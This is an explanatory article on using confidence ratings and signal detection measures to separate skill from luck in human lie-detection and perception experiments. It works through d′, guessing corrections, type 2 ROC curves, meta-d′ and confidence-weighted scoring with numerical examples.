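# Using confidence ratings to separate skill from luck in human detection experiments

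## What a correct answer can and cannot show

In a detection experiment, people judge which of two things they have been presented with, such as a faint tone or silence, a lie or an honest statement, or a photograph or a computer-made picture. The researcher counts each person's correct answers. Some come from skill and some from luck, since anyone who guesses between two options will be right about half the time. In many experiments, people therefore also rate how sure they are of each answer, on the theory that they should, on average, be more confident when they are right through skill than when they are right by luck.

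Suppose a person watches 20 short video clips and answers "lie" or "truth" after each one. Researchers call this person the judge and the speaker in each clip the sender. The sender is lying in ten clips and telling the truth in the other ten. The judge gets 14 right, an accuracy of 70%. This set-up is realistic, since the worked example in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis* (Zloteanu and Vuorre, 2024) is based on an experiment that also used sets of ten lies and ten truths. The tutorial puts the average accuracy in the field at 54%, so 70% looks impressive, but the judge could owe some of it to luck.

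A person with no information about the 20 clips would average ten correct answers, so the chance level is 50%. Tossing a coin for each clip would also average 50%. Answering "truth" every time would score 50% too, but only because half the clips are lies. If 18 of the 20 were truthful, a person who always answered "truth" would score 90% without any information about the clips.

### Sensitivity and response bias

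Two judges can each get 14 answers right with different mixes of errors. Researchers distinguish such judges using signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception and later to memory, medical diagnosis and lie detection. Calling a lie a lie is a hit, and calling a truth a lie is a false alarm. If a judge answers "lie" to six of the ten lies and two of the ten truths, the hit rate H is 0.6, the false-alarm rate F is 0.2, and the 14 correct answers consist of six lies and eight truths.

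In the theory, each clip gives the judge some amount of internal evidence, a feeling that this sender is lying. The feeling varies from clip to clip, but lies on average produce more of it than truths do, so the two kinds of clip form two overlapping bell curves. The judge sets a cut-off, the criterion, and answers "lie" whenever the feeling exceeds it. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is the distance of the criterion from the point where the curves cross. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, give the standard formulas:

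d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.6) is 0.25 and z(0.2) is −0.84. The judge's d′ is therefore 0.25 + 0.84 = 1.09, where 0 would mean no ability to tell lies from truths. The bias c is 0.29, and a positive value means the judge leans towards answering "truth". Most judges in lie-detection experiments lean the same way, a tendency researchers call truth bias.

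Here are four judges who all get 14 of the 20 clips right:

| Hits (of 10 lies) | False alarms (of 10 truths) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| 7 | 3 | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.28 | 0.64 |

The judge in the top row calls 14 clips lies and the judge in the bottom row calls only six lies, yet their accuracy is identical. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) warn in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that most simple scores, including the proportion correct, mix sensitivity with bias. Their example is factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This usually happens because the inspectors' response bias changes, so remedies for declining sensitivity would not work.

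The mixture also makes accuracy depend on the proportion of lies in the test. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, the communication researcher Timothy Levine describes a model he developed with Hee Sun Park, in which overall accuracy is the accuracy on truths times the share of truths, plus the accuracy on lies times the share of lies. The judge in the example, who is right on 80% of truths and 60% of lies, would score 78% on a test with nine truths for every lie and 62% on a test with nine lies for every truth.

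When judges see equal numbers of lies and truths, accuracy ranks them reasonably well. *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results*, a reanalysis of 14 experiments with 2,349 respondents and 32,776 judgments, found that percent correct and sensitivity were almost perfectly correlated, but that the raw and signal-detection estimates of bias diverged.

d′ has weaknesses of its own. It is free of bias only if both curves are normal and equally wide, and Stanislaw and Todorov point out that yes-or-no answers cannot test this; a researcher needs graded ratings. Short tests cause a more practical problem. A judge with four hits and no false alarms also has 14 right, but z(0) is minus infinity, so d′ is infinite. One common repair replaces the zero rate with half a false alarm out of ten and gives a d′ of 1.39. Another adds 0.5 to the hits and to the false alarms and 1 to the number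 of clips of each kind, and gives 1.46. Neither number is more than a rough guide after 20 clips.

### Could a guesser have scored 14?

A judge who guesses on all 20 clips is equally likely to produce any of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) patterns of right and wrong answers. Of these, 60,460 contain 14 or more right answers, so the probability of doing at least this well by guessing is 0.058, or about one in 17. The judge's score therefore just misses the usual 5% standard for beating chance. Fifteen right answers would have met it, because the probability of guessing at least 15 correctly is 0.021.

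The figure of 0.058 is the probability that a judge who was guessing would score this well. The probability that a judge with this score was guessing is different, because it also depends on how common skilled judges are. In a field where the average judge gets 54% and hardly anyone does much better, a score of 70% on 20 clips is more likely to come from an ordinary judge who got lucky than from an exceptional one.

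A confidence interval is more informative than the test because it shows which levels of true accuracy are compatible with the score. True accuracy is the share of clips this judge would get right over an endless supply of similar ones. For 14 correct out of 20, the exact 95% interval runs from 46% to 88%, so the judge could be slightly worse than chance or right nearly nine times in ten. A judge with a true accuracy of 46% would score 14 or more only 2.5% of the time, and a judge at 88% would score 14 or fewer equally rarely.

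Exact intervals tend to be wider than necessary. For small samples, *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) recommends either of two alternatives. One of them, the Wilson interval, runs from 48% to 85% here. The length of the test affects the interval much more than the choice of method does. With 140 right out of 200, the interval would shrink to 63–76%.

Real experiments are often even shorter than the example. Levine et al. (2022), in *The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size*, report that the median experiment in a large meta-analysis asked each judge for 16 judgments. On 16 clips, a judge needs 12 right, or 75%, to beat chance at the 5% level. Levine et al. compare a judge's answers to the items on a school test. Nobody would grade a student on a single true-or-false question, because a score becomes more reliable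 as the number of items grows.

They also reanalysed an experiment in which 50 people each judged nearly 400 short answers from the other participants. Accuracy averaged 55%, with a standard deviation between judges of only 3 percentage points. In a test of that length, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.5 points among equally skilled judges, so the judges' skill could have differed only slightly. With 20 clips, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points. Someone whose true accuracy is 55% will score 14 or more out of 20 about one time in eight, and would need to judge roughly 600 clips to have an 80% chance of meeting the 5% standard.

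The binomial calculation ignores variation among senders. In the same data, accuracy varied more from sender to sender (a standard deviation of 8 points) than from judge to judge. Some liars are easy to spot, and a judge who draws several of them will do well on that set of clips and worse on the next. If the 20 clips come from only a few senders, even the wide interval above is too narrow to describe accuracy on lies in general.

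### The correction for guessing

School testers worked on a version of this problem long ago. Students who do not know the answer to a multiple-choice question can still pick the right option, and examiners wanted to take those marks away again. The classical correction assumes that a person knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, with a chance g of being right on each guess. Accuracy P is then k + (1 − k)g, and solving for k gives

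k = (P − g) / (1 − g)

For the judge with 70% correct, k is (0.7 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.4. By this estimate, the judge knew eight of the 20 clips and guessed on the other 12, getting six of those right. The formula treats all six errors as unlucky guesses. With two options, a guess is as likely to be right as wrong, so on average there are as many lucky hits as errors.

The eight and six are rough estimates. Applying the same formula to the ends of the exact interval gives a range of zero to 76% for the share of clips the judge can really identify.

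The larger problem is that the formula assumes the judge either knows the answer or has no information at all. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called this assumption "usually totally implausible" for people taking tests. *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions* lists some of the reasons: people have partial knowledge, can rule out some of the options, and differ in how willing they are to gamble. *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests* (1988), a teaching module from the National Council on Measurement in Education, rejects even the name "correction for guessing", because the corrected scores do not approximate what people would have scored without guessing.

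Perception researchers had their own know-or-guess model, in which a signal either crosses a threshold in the observer or has no effect at all. The National Academies' *Detection Sensitivity and Response Bias* gives it as HR = p + (1 − p) × FAR, where HR is the hit rate, FAR the false-alarm rate and p the share of signals that cross the threshold. Only signals can cross it, so in a lie-detection test, where lies are the signals, the judge can recognise lies but never truths. For the judge with six hits and two false alarms, p is 0.5. Under this model, the judge recognised five lies, caught one more by guessing, and guessed "truth" correctly eight times. That is five clips known and nine guessed correctly, compared with eight and six under the classical correction. Both splits describe the same answers and differ only in how they assume the judge reached them.

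Experiments went against the threshold model. It predicts that hits and false alarms rise together along a straight line as an observer becomes more willing to say "yes", but the measured points lie on a curve close to the one signal detection theory predicts. The difference is large enough to mislead. Under the threshold model, an observer with a constant d′ of 1 would seem to detect 22% of signals when cautious enough to give 5% false alarms, and 68% when lax enough to give 50%.

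Lie detection may still fit the know-or-guess model better than hearing a tone does. Levine explains the 54% average by "a few transparent liars". A small share of people lie so badly that they usually give themselves away, while most lie well enough to pass. Under the correction formula, 54% accuracy corresponds to judges knowing about 8% of the items and guessing at the rest, which fits his account. But Levine et al. also describe senders who seem honest when lying and dishonest when telling the truth, and judges do systematically worse than chance on them. Judges who lacked information about such a sender would score at chance over an equal mix of that person's lies and truths. To do worse, they must be picking up misleading evidence, which the correction for guessing does not account for.

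### Lucky guesses and lucky totals

So far, "luck" has meant two things. A lucky guess is a correct answer that the judge gives without usable evidence about that item. A lucky total is a score higher than the judge's ability would produce on average.

A judge can make lucky guesses without getting a lucky total. Suppose a judge gets 14 of 20 clips right. If the judge knew eight and guessed right on six of the other 12, those six guesses were lucky, but 14 was the expected total. If the judge guessed on all 20, all 14 correct answers were lucky guesses, and the total was also lucky, at four above the expected 10. In a large enough group of guessers, someone will get a much luckier total.

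A longer test makes a lucky total less likely, because good and bad luck even out, but it doesn't identify the lucky guesses. Over 2,000 clips, a judge who knows the answer for 40% will get those 800 right and guess correctly on about 600 of the rest. The researcher can then estimate the 40% quite precisely, but still can't tell which of the roughly 1,400 correct answers were guesses.

Accuracy cannot show which correct answers were lucky, however long the test, because it counts every correct answer the same. Even if the researcher knew that exactly six of the judge's 14 correct answers were lucky, there would be 3,003 ways to choose the six, and the score would not show which choice was right. d′ does not help either, because it is calculated from the same counts and describes the judge's performance over the whole set.

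To separate lucky answers from known ones, the researcher needs a measure that varies from one answer to the next, and a confidence rating is the obvious choice. At its simplest, the judge marks each answer "sure" or "unsure". If the judge either knew or guessed each answer, and could always tell which, they would mark the eight known clips "sure" and get them all right, and mark the 12 guesses "unsure" and get half of them right. The six correct answers marked "unsure" would then be the lucky ones. Maniscalco and Lau describe the rating as a second detection task, in which people try to tell their own correct answers from their mistakes.

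Some university teachers already use confidence ratings in grading. The Physiological Society's *Certainty-based marking at UCL and Imperial College* describes a scheme in which a student's mark depends on both the answer and how certain the student was of it. The scheme is based on the view that "a lucky guess is not knowledge" and that counting it as knowledge adds noise to the score. Two students who give the same answers can get different marks if only one of them could tell which answers were reliable.

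Confidence ratings are less certain to help when people judge lies. People can feel certain for bad reasons, and a nervous but honest sender may leave a judge both confident and wrong. Zloteanu and Vuorre also note that signal detection theory does not treat guessing as a separate process. If evidence comes in degrees, many correct answers are neither known nor purely lucky, and a low rating may mean only that the judge had some evidence, but not much.

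## What theory predicts about confidence in skilled and lucky answers

How well confidence ratings can separate lucky answers from skilled ones depends on how people reach their answers. If evidence comes in degrees, even a judge with perfect insight will be sure of some wrong answers and unsure of many right ones.

### Two models of a "sure" answer

Suppose a judge is right 69% of the time on a test with equal numbers of lies and truths. Under the threshold model, the judge knows 38% of the answers and guesses the rest. If the judge marks exactly the known answers "sure", confident mistakes should never happen. Assuming that people sometimes say "sure" when they are guessing would explain such mistakes, but the model would then lose its sharpest prediction, which is that they never happen.

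Signal detection theory leads to a different prediction, which takes only a few lines to derive. Let x be the judge's evidence on one clip, measured from the midpoint between the two bell curves, so that lies average d′/2 and truths average −d′/2. An unbiased judge answers "lie" when x is above zero and "truth" when it is below. At any x, the height of the lie curve is proportional to exp(−(x − d′/2)²/2) and the height of the truth curve to exp(−(x + d′/2)²/2). Dividing one by the other cancels the squared terms and leaves exp(d′x). When lies and truths are equally common, this ratio is also the odds that the clip is a lie. The probability that the judge's answer is right is therefore

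P(correct | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d′|x|))

With a d′ of 1, overall accuracy is 69%, as in the example above. Answers are right 50% of the time when |x| is 0, 73% of the time when it is 1, and 88% of the time when it is 2. Accuracy climbs smoothly with the strength of the evidence and never reaches 100%. If this judge says "sure" whenever |x| is above 1, the two models give the same accuracy and the same share of "sure" answers, but differ on everything else:

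| | Know or guess | Graded evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 69% | 69% |
| Answers marked "sure" | 38% | 38% |
| Accuracy when "sure" | 100% | 82% |
| Accuracy when "unsure" | 50% | 61% |

Under the graded model, every answer mixes skill and luck. If the judge gives 100 answers when |x| is exactly 1, about 73 will be right, and the correction for guessing would count 46 of those as known and 27 as lucky. But the judge had equally strong evidence for all 100 answers, so no fact about the judge separates the 46 from the 27, or the right answers from the wrong ones. An answer is pure luck only when x is zero. As x moves away from zero, answers go from mostly luck to mostly skill.

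The formula assumes an unbiased judge. The earlier judge with six hits and two false alarms leaned towards "truth", with a d′ of 1.09 and a criterion of 0.29. This judge answers "truth" to clips with x between 0 and 0.29, even though these clips are more likely to be lies. Just below the criterion, that answer is right only 42% of the time. A truth-biased judge should therefore do slightly worse than chance on some clips, even when the evidence is sound.

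### Why an ideal judge cannot spot the lucky guesses

An ideal judge, whose confidence follows |x| exactly, knows which answers are close to guesses but cannot tell which of those guesses are right. Any feeling that distinguished the right guesses from the wrong ones would be evidence about the clips, and the judge would already have used it to choose the answers.

This limits resolution, and the limit is lower for harder tasks. The table shows what the equal-variance model predicts for an ideal, unbiased judge. The last column is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer rests on stronger evidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

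| d′ | Accuracy | Average strength of evidence, right answers | Average strength of evidence, wrong answers | Probability that the right answer has more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 69% | 1.01 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 1.64 | 0.44 | 0.90 |

When d′ is 3, the judge makes few mistakes, and most of them come from clips that fell just on the wrong side of the midpoint. The judge feels unsure about these, as an ideal judge should. When d′ is 0.5, the two bell curves overlap so much that strong evidence for the wrong answer is nearly as common as strong evidence for the right one, so confidence is a poor guide to which answers are right. At the 54% accuracy typical of lie detection, the predicted difference in confidence between right and wrong answers almost disappears.

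Under the threshold model, a judge with 69% accuracy who marks known answers "sure" and guesses "unsure" would score 0.78 on the measure in the last column, compared with 0.66 for the ideal judge under graded evidence. A researcher who expects the threshold result will conclude that judges have poor insight when they may be doing as well as graded evidence allows.

### The type 2 ROC curve

Psychologists call the judgment about the clip the type 1 task and the confidence rating the type 2 task. High confidence in a right answer is a type 2 hit, and high confidence in a wrong answer is a type 2 false alarm. Researchers choose where "high" begins, so they usually try every possible dividing line.

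Here are the ratings of an invented judge who saw 100 lies and 100 truths and got 140 of the 200 right:

| Confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers | Accuracy | Share of right answers rated this high or higher | Share of wrong answers rated this high or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (highest) | 28 | 6 | 82% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 42 | 12 | 78% | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 42 | 24 | 64% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
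| 1 (lowest) | 28 | 18 | 61% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If only a rating of 4 counts as high, the type 2 hit rate is 0.20 and the type 2 false-alarm rate is 0.10. If 3 also counts, they are 0.50 and 0.30. The type 2 receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for each dividing line and joins the points, starting from zero. If confidence had nothing to do with accuracy, the points would lie on the diagonal. The further the curve bows above the diagonal, the better the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones.

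The area under this curve, AUROC2, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The table contains 140 × 60 = 8,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher rating in 4,032 of them, and the two ratings tie in 2,184, so AUROC2 is (4,032 + 1,092) / 8,400 = 0.61. A value of 0.5 means confidence is uninformative, and 1 means every right answer has a higher rating than every wrong one.

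An AUROC2 of 0.61 may be good or poor, depending on the difficulty of the test. An unbiased judge with 70% accuracy has a d′ of 1.05, and an ideal judge with that d′ would reach about 0.67 on a finely graded scale. A score of 0.61 would be better than ideal for a judge with a d′ of 0.5 and poor for one with a d′ of 2. AUROC2 alone therefore cannot be used to compare two judges' insight unless they are equally accurate.

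Putting the type 2 hit and false-alarm rates into the ordinary formula for d′ gives a result that depends on how freely the judge uses high ratings. Barrett, Dienes and Seth (2013) explain why in *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models*. The formula is valid only for two bell curves, but the evidence behind right answers and the evidence behind wrong answers form truncated curves, cut off at the judge's criterion. For example, an ideal, unbiased judge with a d′ of 2 who reports high confidence whenever the evidence is more than 0.5 standard deviations from the criterion has a "type 2 d′" of 1.12. With a cut-off of 1 it is 1.30, and with a cut-off of 2 it is 1.50, although the judge's insight is the same throughout.

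### Meta-d′ and M-ratio

Maniscalco and Lau solved the problem by working backwards. Their measure, meta-d′, is the sensitivity that an ideal judge would need in order to produce the ratings the real judge gave. The estimation goes as follows:

1. Calculate d′ and the criterion c from the answers alone, ignoring the ratings.
2. Sort the answers into four groups (right "lie", wrong "lie", right "truth" and wrong "truth") and count how often the judge used each rating in each group.
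3. Imagine an ideal judge who uses the same evidence for the answer and the rating. This judge has one criterion for choosing the answer and, on either side of it, further cut-offs for choosing the rating. Areas under the two bell curves then give the expected share of each rating in each group.
4. Adjust the ideal judge's sensitivity and confidence cut-offs until the expected shares fit the real counts as closely as possible. Keep the ratio of criterion to sensitivity equal to the real judge's c/d′, so that the two have comparable response bias.
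5. Take the best-fitting sensitivity as meta-d′, and divide it by d′ to get M-ratio.

As an example of step 3, if an unbiased judge has a d′ of 2, 84% of the lie curve is above the criterion at 0, and 50% is above a confidence cut-off at 1. The judge should therefore give high confidence to 0.50/0.84, or 59%, of the right "lie" answers. For the truth curve, the areas are 16% and 2.3%, so the judge should give high confidence to 14% of the wrong "lie" answers.

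For the judge with 140 right answers, the procedure gives a meta-d′ of about 0.7, assuming the same pattern of ratings for "lie" and "truth" answers. The judge's d′ for telling lies from truths is 1.05, so M-ratio is also about 0.7. The judge tells right answers from wrong ones only as well as an ideal judge with a d′ of 0.7 would. These estimates are rough because they are based on only 200 answers.

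An M-ratio of 1 means that the ratings separate right from wrong answers as well as the model allows for the judge's d′. A value below 1 means that the ratings reflect only some of the information behind the answers, and at 0 they do not separate right from wrong answers at all. A value above 1 means that the ratings separate them better than the model allows for that d′, so either the judge had information for the rating that did not go into the answer, or one of the model's assumptions is false.

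Meta-d′ measures how well a person's confidence ratings pick out their correct answers, while M-ratio divides meta-d′ by d′ to measure how well the person uses the available evidence. Maniscalco and Lau compare two people who both have a meta-d′ of 1, one with a d′ of 1 and the other with a d′ of 2. Their ratings are equally good at picking out correct answers, but their M-ratios are 1 and 0.5, so the less accurate person makes better use of the evidence. Meta-d′ is more relevant for separating skill from luck in a set of answers, because a judge who can barely tell lies from truths may have an M-ratio of 1 and still give ratings that identify hardly any lucky guesses.

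Both measures describe performance without explaining it. Maniscalco and Lau simulated ten million trials for an observer with a d′ of 2 whose evidence picked up extra noise, with a standard deviation of 1, before the confidence rating. Meta-d′ fell to 1.07, which gives an M-ratio of 0.53. Other faults, such as a poor memory of the clip or a habit of ignoring some of the evidence, could produce the same figure. Barrett and colleagues tested meta-d′ on judges whose ratings rested on degraded or improved evidence. It usually tracked the change well and stayed stable when the cut-offs moved, but it became unstable in relatively extreme cases.

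### Assumptions that can fail

The calculation assumes two bell curves of equal width. This is usually wrong in tasks where people say whether something is present or absent, because the evidence varies more when there is a signal. In *Correcting for Unequal Variance in Signal Detection Models Using Response Time*, Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026) analysed 11 datasets on people detecting faint visual targets. They estimated from the confidence ratings that the target-present curve was on average 1.52 times as wide as the target-absent curve. Ordinary d′ averaged 1.85, which was 29% higher than a version that allows for unequal widths. It overestimated performance most for people who rarely said "yes". Miyoshi and colleagues consider the equal-width assumption safer when people choose between two patterns, such as left and right tilt.

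Unequal widths can also be mistaken for a difference in insight. If the signal curve is wider, very strong evidence almost always comes from a signal, while weak evidence could come from either source. Confidence will then separate right from wrong better for "yes" answers than for "no" answers, even if the judge rates both equally well. Maniscalco and Lau simulated data with unequal widths and found that a model with equal widths, but better insight into one kind of answer, fitted them well. The unequal-width model also fitted data simulated from the other model. If confidence tracks accuracy better for "yes" answers, a researcher therefore cannot tell from the ratings alone whether the cause is unequal widths or better insight.

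Lie detection could behave like a present/absent task, even though it might look like a choice between two patterns. Levine's account, in which a few liars are transparent, implies a lie curve with a long upper tail. That would violate the assumptions that the curves are normal and equally wide.

Arnold, Clendinen and colleagues (2024), in *The Precision Test of metacognitive sensitivity and confidence criteria*, show that skewed or heavy-tailed evidence can make meta-d′ too low. A researcher would then see an M-ratio below 1 and wrongly conclude that the judge had poor insight, even though the judge used the same evidence for the decision and the confidence rating. They argue that such evidence is common in vision, and that existing checks are too insensitive to detect departures from normality large enough to matter. Their alternative uses stimuli that vary along a scale, such as the tilt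 of a line, and compares how sharply people switch from "left" to "right" with how sharply they switch from low to high confidence. The two should be equally sharp if both rest on the same information. The method is hard to apply to lies because they do not vary along a measured scale.

Even with well-behaved evidence, M-ratio combines two processes that have opposite effects on it. Mamassian and de Gardelle (2025), in *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data*, separate them. Confidence noise is random error that affects the rating but not the answer. Confidence boost is information that affects the rating but came too late for the answer, or that the judge did not use when choosing it. The boost runs from 0, where the rating uses only the evidence behind the answer, to 1, where the sensory noise behind the answer has no effect on the rating. An experimenter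 could create a boost of 1 by telling people what the stimulus was after they answered but before they rated their confidence.

Noise lowers M-ratio and boost raises it, so a judge with high levels of both can appear ideal. With only two confidence levels, noise and boost are almost impossible to separate. In one of Mamassian and de Gardelle's examples, a noise of 0.5 with a boost of 0.2 produces exactly the same type 2 hit and false-alarm rates as a noise of 1.39 with a boost of 1. Experiments with more confidence levels or several levels of difficulty can distinguish them. In a lie-detection experiment, a boost could arise when judges answer quickly and then think of something the sender said.

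A high M-ratio can also come from mixing easy and hard items, which Mamassian and de Gardelle warn artificially inflates the measure. Suppose half the clips are easy, with a d′ of 2, and half are impossible, with a d′ of 0. Overall accuracy is 67%. A judge who marks the easy clips "sure" and the impossible ones "unsure" gets an AUROC2 of 0.69, while an ideal judge with 67% accuracy on clips of uniform difficulty gets about 0.64. The first judge beats the ideal score only by noticing which clips were easy. This does help to separate skilled answers from lucky ones, so it is a problem only for researchers who read the score as a measure of self-knowledge. Tests of lie detection routinely mix difficulties because some senders are much easier to read than others.

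### Which model fits people's ratings

The ideal judge is a standard of comparison, and real people may produce their ratings quite differently. In *How Do Humans Give Confidence?*, Shekhar and Rahnev (2023) compared 14 models of how people produce confidence ratings. They left out threshold models as "largely abandoned", so their results do not directly test the know-or-guess account.

Shekhar and Rahnev used data from three large experiments on simple visual judgments. In the first, 59 people decided whether a grid contained more Xs or more Os, with about 3,350 usable trials each and a single level of difficulty. In the second, 20 people judged the tilt of a faint striped patch at three levels of contrast, for 2,800 trials each. In the third, 45 people judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right, for 1,600 trials each at eight levels of difficulty. Shekhar and Rahnev fitted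 each model to each person's answers and ratings and compared the fits, with a penalty for extra parameters. They also generated artificial data from each model to check that they could identify which model had produced it. They could for most models, but one was almost always mistaken for another.

For the letters and the stripes, the best model was signal detection theory with confidence cut-offs that vary from trial to trial, with more variation in the cut-offs for high confidence than in those for low confidence. This implies that the boundary between "fairly sure" and "certain" is the least stable part of the scale. Across the three experiments, adding this variation to the model significantly improved the fit for 54% of people, and the plain model was enough for the rest.

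For the moving dots, the best model assumes that people base their confidence only on the evidence for the answer they chose. The same model was among the three worst for the letters and the stripes, partly because it always implies an M-ratio of about 0.5, while people's M-ratios vary widely.

People's confidence in their wrong answers helps to explain the switch. In the plain model, this confidence should fall as a task gets easier, because the remaining mistakes rest on weaker evidence (from 0.71 at a d′ of 0.5 to 0.53 at a d′ of 2 in the earlier table). It did fall with the stripes, but with the dots it rose as the task got easier. Shekhar and Rahnev suggest that people could see when the dots were moving together and took this as a sign that they were probably right. A model that combined wobbling cut-offs with this kind of cue fit both the stripes and the dots well, though it did not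 come first on every measure.

The finding about the dots suggests that confidence may be an unreliable way to identify luck. Judges can feel sure because the material is clear, even when they have misread it. A lie-detection judge might likewise feel sure about a sender who speaks clearly and at length, whether or not the judgment is correct.

An M-ratio above 1 is, by itself, a weak sign that someone kept gathering evidence after answering. In the letters and stripes experiments, 12 of the 79 people had an M-ratio above 1. If they had gathered more evidence after answering, a model with post-decision evidence should have fitted them better than the plain model, but it did so for none of them. With the moving dots, it fitted better for 15 of the 27 people with an M-ratio above 1.

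A model in which high- and low-confidence answers come from separate channels, one conscious and one unconscious, ranked among the three worst in every experiment. It differs from the know-or-guess model because its unconscious channel still carries some information. But its poor performance counts against the idea that sure and unsure answers are different in kind, at least in simple visual tasks.

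### Is confidence a probability?

The formula for P(correct | x) gives the confidence an ideal judge should report. According to the Bayesian confidence hypothesis, people compute this probability correctly, knowing how hard the task is. Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *Challenging the Bayesian confidence hypothesis in perceptual decision-making*, tested this hypothesis against the simpler alternative that people rate the raw strength of the evidence.

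The two accounts predict different ratings when difficulty varies. Evidence of strength 1 makes an answer 62% likely to be right when d′ is 0.5, 73% when it is 1, and 88% when it is 2. People who report probabilities should therefore need less evidence for a given rating when the task is easy. To be 73% sure, they would need evidence of strength 2 in the hardest of these conditions and 0.5 in the easiest. People who rate raw strength will keep the same cut-offs throughout.

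Xue and colleagues ran the test on three sets of data, each from 20 people judging the tilt of striped patches at three levels of difficulty. The first was the striped-patch data from the 14-model comparison, in which people were not told how hard each trial was. The second came from a new experiment in which a cue before every trial showed its difficulty. The third came from another new experiment, in which the difficulty stayed the same for 120 trials at a time and people learned after each trial whether they had been right, which made the probabilities as easy to learn as possible.

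In all three sets, the cut-offs stayed much steadier in terms of raw evidence than in terms of probability. On a scale where 0 means no movement, the cut-offs shifted from hard to easy trials by 0.09, 0.17 and 0.19 in raw evidence, and by 0.44, 0.46 and 0.51 in log odds, a way of expressing probability. In eight pairs of fitted models that differed only in which of the two quantities people rate, the raw-evidence version outperformed the other in every pair and every experiment.

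This is strong evidence against the exact hypothesis, but there are reasons not to extend the conclusion further. The study comes from the same laboratory as the comparison of 14 models and shares one of its data sets, so the two are not independent. The Bayesian models did badly in both, but all the tasks were simple visual ones. People also changed with practice. In the first half of the experiment with feedback, the cut-offs moved by 0.24 in raw evidence and 0.77 in log odds, but in the second half the two shifts were almost equal, at 0.47 and 0.52. The paper still interprets the later pattern as favouring raw evidence, but longer training might bring people closer to true probabilities. The paper also accepts that raw evidence can stand in for the probability of being right.

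The dispute matters more when researchers use the percentages themselves than when they use only the order of the ratings. On a test of uniform difficulty, stronger evidence always means a higher probability of being right, so both accounts rank the answers in the same order and predict the same AUROC2 and meta-d′. But if people rate raw evidence, answers given at "80%" will be right less often on a hard test than on an easy one, and good calibration on one test will not carry over to the other.

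## Scores that combine confidence with correctness

After collecting confidence ratings, a researcher still has to turn them into a score. Suppose two judges, A and B, each watch 20 clips, get 14 right, and mark 10 answers "sure" and 10 "unsure".

| | Sure, right | Sure, wrong | Unsure, right | Unsure, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 9 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Judge B | 7 | 3 | 7 | 3 |

A and B are both 70% accurate, but A was unsure about five of A's six wrong answers. B is right equally often when sure and when unsure, so B's ratings don't help identify which answers to trust.

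As before, the correction for guessing gives both judges eight known answers and six lucky ones. Applied separately to A's sure and unsure answers, it gives eight known answers and one lucky one among the sure, and five lucky ones among the unsure. For B it gives four known answers and three lucky ones in each group. So only A's ratings show roughly which correct answers were lucky. The scores below are meant to capture this difference without assuming that people either know or guess.

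### Confidence-weighted accuracy

The simplest method is to count confident answers more heavily. If c is the weight of an answer and x is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, confidence-weighted accuracy is

W = Σcx / Σc

Suppose a correct answer earns 3 points if the judge was sure and 1 point if the judge was unsure. Each judge can earn at most 40 points. A earns 27 points on the sure answers and 5 on the unsure ones, for a total of 32, or 80%. B earns 21 and 7, for a total of 28, or 70%.

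W equals ordinary accuracy plus a second term, which is the covariance between weight and correctness divided by the average weight. For A this gives 0.70 + 0.20/2 = 0.80. For B the covariance is zero, so W equals ordinary accuracy. The score therefore mixes accuracy with insight into which answers are right. A judge who got 16 of 20 right and was equally sure of every answer would also score 80%, so W alone cannot show how much of a score comes from each ability.

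Scores that combine confidence with correctness come from school testing. Koevoets-Beach, Kurdi and Balabanoff, in *Considerations for Designing Measures of Confidence*, trace confidence ratings on tests back to the early twentieth century. In 1911 Henmon, one of the first researchers to study them, found that confidence and accuracy generally went together, but warned that confidence "is not a reliable index of accuracy". Studies in the 1930s reported that weighting answers by confidence made test scores more reliable. By 1972 there was enough work for Echternacht to write a 20-page review, *The Use of Confidence Testing in Objective Tests*.

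Weighted scores then lost favour because people differ in how readily they say they are certain, and knowledge does not fully explain the difference. A bolder judge with the same evidence and the same answers as Judge A might mark all 20 answers "sure". The answers would then have equal weight, and the bolder judge would score 70%.

### What the weights cost

Weighting makes the score depend more on some answers than on others, which leaves more room for luck. To see how much more, suppose a judge guesses on every clip and the ratings have nothing to do with which guesses succeed. Each x is then 0 or 1 with equal probability and has a variance of 0.25. Multiplying x by c multiplies its variance by c², the variances of independent answers add up, and dividing the total by Σc divides its variance by (Σc)². The result is

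variance of W = 0.25 Σc² / (Σc)² = 0.25 / n*, where n* = (Σc)² / Σc²

The quantity n* is the number of equally weighted answers that would leave the same amount of luck in the score. For A and B it is 40² / (10 × 9 + 10 × 1) = 1,600 / 100 = 16. Weighting the answers therefore adds as much luck as dropping four of each judge's 20 clips, and the standard deviation of a guesser's score rises from 11.2 to 12.5 percentage points. More extreme weights add more luck. If a judge gave two answers a weight of 10 and the other 18 a weight of 1, n* would be only 6.6.

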